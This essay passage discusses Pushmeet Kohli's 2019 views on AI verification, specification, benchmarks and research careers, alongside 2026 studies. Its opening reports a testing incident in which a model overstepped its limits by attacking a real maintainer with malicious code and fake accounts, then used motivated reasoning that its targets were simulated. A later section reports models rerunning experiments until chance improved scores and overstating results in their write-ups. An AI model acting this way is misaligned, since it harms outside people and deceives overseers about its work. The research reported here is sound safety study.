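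An incident in July 2026 bears on this disagreement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had real internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

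During that run Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have misunderstood who was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode with no internet connection. They edited the summary of the work so far, from just before the model submitted the code, to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

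After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but even after 16 edits it attacked in every sample. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly in part because it more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test.

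So lack of information doesn't explain the attacks, which makes Christiano's worry look more plausible than a simple failure of communication. But "understands and does not care" is also too simple. During the attacks, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. For instance, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest confusion should also produce some mistakes in the other direction, but they found none, and they call this motivated reasoning.

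The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). One explanation they offer is that alignment training carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Kohli would have recognised that as a failure of generalisation. It would mean that a model can have the right concept and still not use it when the task favours different behaviour, which neither he nor Christiano quite described in 2019.

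The o3 results and the AISI replays are a long way from catastrophe. Christiano put the chance that people mishandle AI and lose most of the value of the future at tens of percent, and guessed that Kohli was more optimistic. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah, speaking for himself and not for Google, said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that no argument he had seen made it the default. He argued that companies might train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, which would naturally produce a model that seeks whatever reward it can get within that time. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. The o3 results and the AISI replays fit this picture fairly well, since in both cases the models were cutting corners to finish a task. Shah took little comfort from current models' apparent good behavior, because the problems that worried him begin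 when people can no longer follow what a model is doing.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Wiblin suggested that old software at least stopped when it broke, as Windows did with its blue error screen, while a machine learning system might keep running and do damage. Kohli didn't accept the distinction, since ordinary programs can also fail by running forever. He thought the underlying problem was the same, though the complexity was of a different kind.

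Kohli took encouragement from termination analysis, which tries to prove that a program will eventually stop. To him, it showed that a problem can be impossible to solve in general but still solvable in useful cases. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every possible program, but engineers have good tools that settle it for many of the programs people write. A typical proof relies on a whole number that gets smaller each time the program repeats a step and can never go below zero, so the repetition has to end.

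Kohli's other lesson from software was that developers can't rely on a known defect going unnoticed, because either nature or an adversary will expose it. By nature he meant ordinary use, in which enough people doing enough different things eventually hit the bug. Shah raised a possibility beyond these two in the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of AI safety research. While discussing another researcher's work in 2019, he said he was much more worried about an AI system that deliberately works against people, and so would look for defects itself, than about one that causes a catastrophe by accident.

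Termination, however, is unusually easy to specify, and all the difficulty lies in proving it. Kohli thought specification was the harder problem in AI, because "you can only verify what you can specify." His team could write down what it wanted to prove about small changes to an image, but there is no equation for a concept like "cat" to check the network against. The history of termination analysis is therefore a reason for optimism about proofs, but it offers little evidence about whether researchers can write the specifications.

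In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah liked the comparison with software and agreed that engineers had faced similar problems before, but he thought the lack of a formal specification made the AI problem different in kind. A mistake in a traffic light can also do very serious harm, but he guessed that engineers can state formally what a traffic light must never do, such as showing green to two streams of cars that cross. Nobody can formally specify what people want from a very powerful AI system. Shah acknowledged that Kohli wanted research on learning specifications. He suspected that Kohli would disagree with him about the difference in kind, but he wasn't sure why.

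Shah seems right about this. Developers have since avoided the problem by writing down what they want in ordinary language, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models. Language models can interpret such documents better than any system could in 2019, which partly answers Kohli's question about what language people would use to specify the behaviour of a general system. But no verifier can take "be honest" as an input, so somebody has to judge whether a given action complies, and they can only do so for the cases they think to test.

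In one test in the AISI replays, Järviniemi and colleagues kept the 16 edits and added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. The instruction clearly helped. Mythos 5 attacked in three of 25 samples, when it had attacked every time without it. With so few samples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Such instructions also normally come from the developer or user, and a model might give them more weight there. Still, the instruction was about as clear as it could be, and even a 3% failure rate would be terrible for a traffic light.

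### Benchmarks and forecasts

Kohli thought that vague definitions of tasks also mislead people about how fast AI is improving. A system that scores very well on ImageNet has solved a data set, but not necessarily the problem of recognising images. Likewise, a machine that transcribes speech quickly and fairly accurately may be better than a human for most purposes, but nobody would rely on it at the United Nations if a wrong word could start a war. When Wiblin mentioned surveys in which AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI ran from five years to never, Kohli said the researchers were answering different questions and would disagree less if they first agreed on what the question meant. A 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues supports his point. They asked some machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined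 forecast gave even odds within 45 years. They asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the forecast gave even odds within 122 years, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. But wording can't account for all of the disagreement. On the question about tasks, researchers from Asia expected the milestone in 30 years and those from North America in 74. Kohli also said that some of the spread would remain because people have different information and biases.

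## Kohli's advice on entering AI research and doing it well

Kohli's career advice comes near the end of the interview, and much of it follows from his view that defining a task is harder than solving it. Wiblin asked how someone who already knew a fair amount of machine learning could make DeepMind want to hire them. Kohli advised thinking about important problems that others were overlooking, especially questions nobody was asking yet but people would be asking in two, five or ten years. A researcher can borrow or invent the techniques afterwards.

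### Building something and breaking it

Kohli gave no method for recognising such a question in advance. His closest advice was to follow a habit he thought people underrated, which was to build something, even something very simple, make it go wrong, and work out why. He suggested starting with MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits, by drawing a four that 20 people would accept as a four and trying to get a trained classifier to classify it as a one. This can be done by hand, while his own team's adversarial testing required a search program.

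People probably learn the most by working out why a model makes a mistake. Suppose a classifier correctly labels fours with an open top but labels one with a closed top as a nine. The training images may have included few fours with closed tops, or the pen may have been too thick. Somebody who draws ten more fours with the same pen, closing the gap a little each time, can start to tell these explanations apart and will learn something about what the training examples left out. Kohli wanted people to approach all of machine learning this way, asking why a tool gives a certain output instead of just applying it.

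Wiblin also asked which research not described as safety work would turn out to matter for safety. Kohli named optimisation, which his team used to reduce violations of a specification.

### Learning from colleagues

Kohli's main advice on becoming productive was to "always be a student." He said the field moved so fast that by the time people reached a conference, two or three newer versions of the work already existed. He kept up by finding out what colleagues were working on and helping them succeed, which teaches the helper a new area and earns the colleague's respect. He gave nearly the same answer when Wiblin asked how computer scientists could improve their soft skills, because someone who is getting real help has a reason to put up with a clumsy explanation.

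This works best for people who already have good colleagues, so it matters where people go. Kohli thought there was no single best place. A university exposes people to many ways of thinking, gives them time to form their own philosophy, and suits those who want to teach or supervise students. DeepMind's strength was that 20 or 30 people could work together on one problem. He said people can prove results about algorithms anywhere, but need a big team to build the next AlphaGo. Kohli was recruiting at the time, though this advice doesn't obviously favour his employer.

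He also made a case for jobs outside research. No single researcher can decide what a task means, so somebody has to ask people what they actually want, which Kohli called a communication problem. When Wiblin asked how, concretely, such roles help with safety, Kohli said that ethicists know about biases in data and what society expects, while lawyers know which regulations a company must follow. A brilliant new reinforcement learning graduate might know neither. These examples concern responsible deployment more than the long-term problems that worried Wiblin. Kohli mostly just asserted that programme managers were necessary. According to the episode page, they coordinate and speed up research, which helps safety only as far as the research does.

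### How Kohli got into research

Kohli studied computer science in India, where a good teacher of automata theory (the study of abstract computing machines) got him interested in formal methods. Microsoft had started a research lab in India and was asking computer science departments across the country to nominate students for four or five internships. Kohli's department nominated him without telling him, and he found out from an email asking whether he could talk in seven or eight hours, at one or two in the morning in India. Half asleep, he described his research, and he also sent a technical paper he had just written. A few weeks later Microsoft invited him to its research lab in Redmond, near Seattle, to work with what he considered one of the best formal methods teams in the world.

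Kohli had planned to finish his degree and stay near his family, not to do a PhD. The researchers at Microsoft talked him into one, and a member of the lab who was moving to a university offered him a place without his applying. His thesis was on optimisation methods, which he used in computer vision. He later returned to Microsoft, where he worked on computer graphics and then on Kinect, a camera system that works out the position of a person's body. He also did projects in game theory, information retrieval and probabilistic programming. He said this range of work made the move to deep learning easy, because anyone who has worked on applications knows that data sets are always biased and knows the tricks people use to get around it.

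Kohli credits luck and good mentors for much of this. He concluded that people should sometimes leap into the unknown, as he did when he left India for an internship that made no sense at the time. That seems reasonable, but somebody had to offer him the internship first. He also told Wiblin that it doesn't matter whether a person is at MIT or an unknown university, because organisations will seek out anyone who thinks deeply about a problem. His own story is poor evidence for this. An equally good student whose department did not nominate them would probably have heard nothing from Microsoft, and interviews with successful researchers leave such students out. The part he controlled was doing research as an undergraduate and having a paper ready to send.

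Chris Olah's route into AI research was stranger than Kohli's. According to 80,000 Hours, he dropped out of university to help defend an acquaintance against bogus criminal charges, worked on machine learning independently, and got an internship at Google Brain without a degree. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he says that unusual choices are much easier once a third party has validated them. The Thiel Fellowship had given him $100,000 to work on things, but he thought the money mattered less than the fact that the adults in his life stopped objecting. Microsoft's invitation may have had a similar effect for Kohli.

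### Whether a PhD is necessary

Kohli said PhDs are not "at all necessary." He said a PhD gives people a lot of time and forces them to think for themselves, but doesn't work out for many because it is so open-ended that they don't know what to do next. He thought a data scientist could learn the same things in a job by continually asking why a model works and what would break it.

A year earlier, Wiblin and Harris (2018) had published a more conventional plan in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. Leike, a researcher on DeepMind's other safety team, recommended studying computer science and mathematics, and taking harder courses even when easier ones seem more relevant. He advised students to publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD, because it lets a university judge how well they do research. He preferred a good supervisor to a very famous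 one, who usually has little time. He also suggested going to the main machine learning conferences after reading the interesting papers closely enough to ask their authors something new.

Leike said a PhD was usually required to get hired as a researcher, though not strictly for research engineers, who build and run the experiments. Kohli was mostly answering a different question, how people learn to do research rather than whom laboratories hire. Leike also said his team cared only about the skills that come with a PhD, not the PhD itself. The two do disagree about how often people pick up those skills elsewhere. Leike had seen people try to become independent AI safety researchers early on, and they tended not to succeed. Olah is a counterexample, but one success is little evidence of how often the attempt works.

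*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) presented engineering as a faster route. Catherine Olsson had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain, and Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford and joined OpenAI. 80,000 Hours reports that Ziegler prepared for his interview for about six weeks, while the PhD might have taken six years, and that he thought many others could do the same. The comparison makes the engineering route look somewhat faster than it is, because anyone Stanford admits to a machine learning PhD has already done most of the preparation before those six weeks begin.

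Some organisations now try to measure applicants' research judgement directly. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors, offered applicants for its summer 2026 cohort a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of the roughly 600 applicants who had reached the third stage for empirical research took it. A test like this gives people without a PhD another way to show what they can do, which is closer to Kohli's view of what matters.

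### Agreed problems and neglected ones

In May 2026 Kohli explained how his science unit at Google DeepMind picks problems, and the rule looks almost like the reverse of what he told job seekers in 2019. Lubroth (2026), in *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence*, gives his four conditions:

1. The field agrees that solving the problem would be transformative.
2. The field agrees that somebody will solve it eventually.
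3. Nearly everyone in the field expects this to take more than five to ten years.
4. Kohli's unit believes the field is right on the first two points and wrong on the third, and that it can solve the problem in a half or a third of the expected time.

Protein structure, the problem behind AlphaFold, was a question other people were already asking. Researchers had built a shared data bank and set up a regular assessment of prediction methods.

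The bet on timing removes part of the conflict. If a field expects a solution in 12 years and Kohli's unit expects one in four, few other groups are likely to be making an all-out attempt now, even though many people think the problem is important. Starting early is then one way to work today on what others will take up in five years. But a question whose importance nobody has recognised fails the first condition, and Kohli recommended that sort of question in 2019.

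A newcomer and a large laboratory also face different risks. Kohli said his unit had taken on roughly two problems a year for eight or nine years, which makes about 17. Suppose each bet had a one in five chance of paying off, independently of the others (an invented figure). The chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.8^{17} \approx 0.98$$

A student who spends a whole PhD on one such bet has a 20% chance of success. Students also can't hire the best people in the field, as Kohli's unit does, and if they chose a problem the field agrees is important, they would be competing with groups that can. A small, overlooked question is probably a better choice.

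Lubroth asked Kohli about a paper in *Nature* which found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists study shrinks by 5%. Kohli thought this narrowing was mostly temporary, because AI reaches fields with plenty of data first and would reach the others later. If he's right, researchers looking for a neglected problem today might do well to look where data is scarce. His own unit has reason to avoid such problems because it wants a clear measure of progress before it starts.

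### Choosing problems when AI does the research

Kohli also told Lubroth that people would keep defining problems for the foreseeable future, while AI did more and more of the work of solving them. He said an AI would need a model of society itself to choose the best problem for humanity, which was not possible yet. *TastyBench*, a LessWrong post, draws a similar distinction within research judgement, between choosing a problem and choosing how to approach it.

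The best evidence on the climbing is favourable to AI. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight unpublished research tasks, such as curating training data or modelling human preferences. The model under test could only describe experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding model, the same one every time, ran them on a single advanced chip for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computation each side needed to reach the same score $s$:

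$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{computation the expert needed to reach } s}{\text{computation the model needed to reach } s}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

In these tasks, though, people had already chosen the problem and written the scoring formula. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the formula from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and told it only that somebody would score its work. Its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never tried the harder version. But the result fits Kohli's view that much of the value lies in defining success.

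Models do worse when they must invent a new method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Sol seems to have copied older work. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were. Two newer models probably knew the paper from their training data and still could not fully match it, so part of the difficulty was carrying out a known idea.

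These results are compatible because *TasteVal* rewards any improvement, including a good combination of known parts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no invented component in any of them or in the human experts' submissions. Epoch AI's test was harder because it chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Prime Intellect reports a similar pattern in a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, but no model produced a fundamentally new method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

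There is less evidence on how to choose a research problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers compare research proposals written by a model. On the 92 clearest pairs, Fable 5 picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, the model's figure could be off by about ten points. The researchers at first agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly about. So a newcomer who follows Kohli's advice to select the right problem will struggle to tell whether they have, and should probably debate the choice with several people before starting.

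Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, complicate Kohli's division of labour. They gave six models, none of them a leading company's best, the literature up to the end of 2025 and compared the models' proposals with papers that people published in 2026. The models matched people's problems much more often than their approaches. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kohli, who predicted the opposite, because an approach is more specific than a problem and human papers also match one another less often on approaches. In machine learning systems, one of the four fields studied, the match rates for human papers were 28% on problems and 4% on approaches. Llama 4 Scout's were lower on both, at most 12% and 1.3%.

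A model's proposal that matches no published paper could also be the kind of overlooked question Kohli had in mind. To check this, Zhong and colleagues asked reviewers who did not know which documents came from models to rate how likely each idea was to succeed. The models' unmatched proposals averaged 47 out of 100, while human papers that matched no model's proposal averaged 72. At least for these models, the unusual ideas were mostly weaker, which supports Kohli's claim that people will keep choosing the problems for now.

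Kohli's advice to break things and find out why has held up well. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed that the strongest human experts began by measuring how much a result varies between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Epoch AI's staff needed the same suspicion of results to spot problems in the write-ups they received. The engineering route that Olsson and Ziegler took looks more exposed to automation, because the agents in these studies were best at implementing somebody else's experiment. That doesn't show that laboratories will hire fewer engineers, but an engineer who can also tell whether a result is real should be harder to replace.

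The pace of AI progress also matters when deciding whether to do a PhD. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, and their tasks leave out much of real research. Still, someone starting a six-year American PhD in 2027 would finish in 2033, after both dates. European PhDs take three or four years but usually require a master's degree first. Leike mentioned that American students can leave with a master's after about two years, and that laboratories sometimes hire people halfway through, so a student can start without assuming either date is right.
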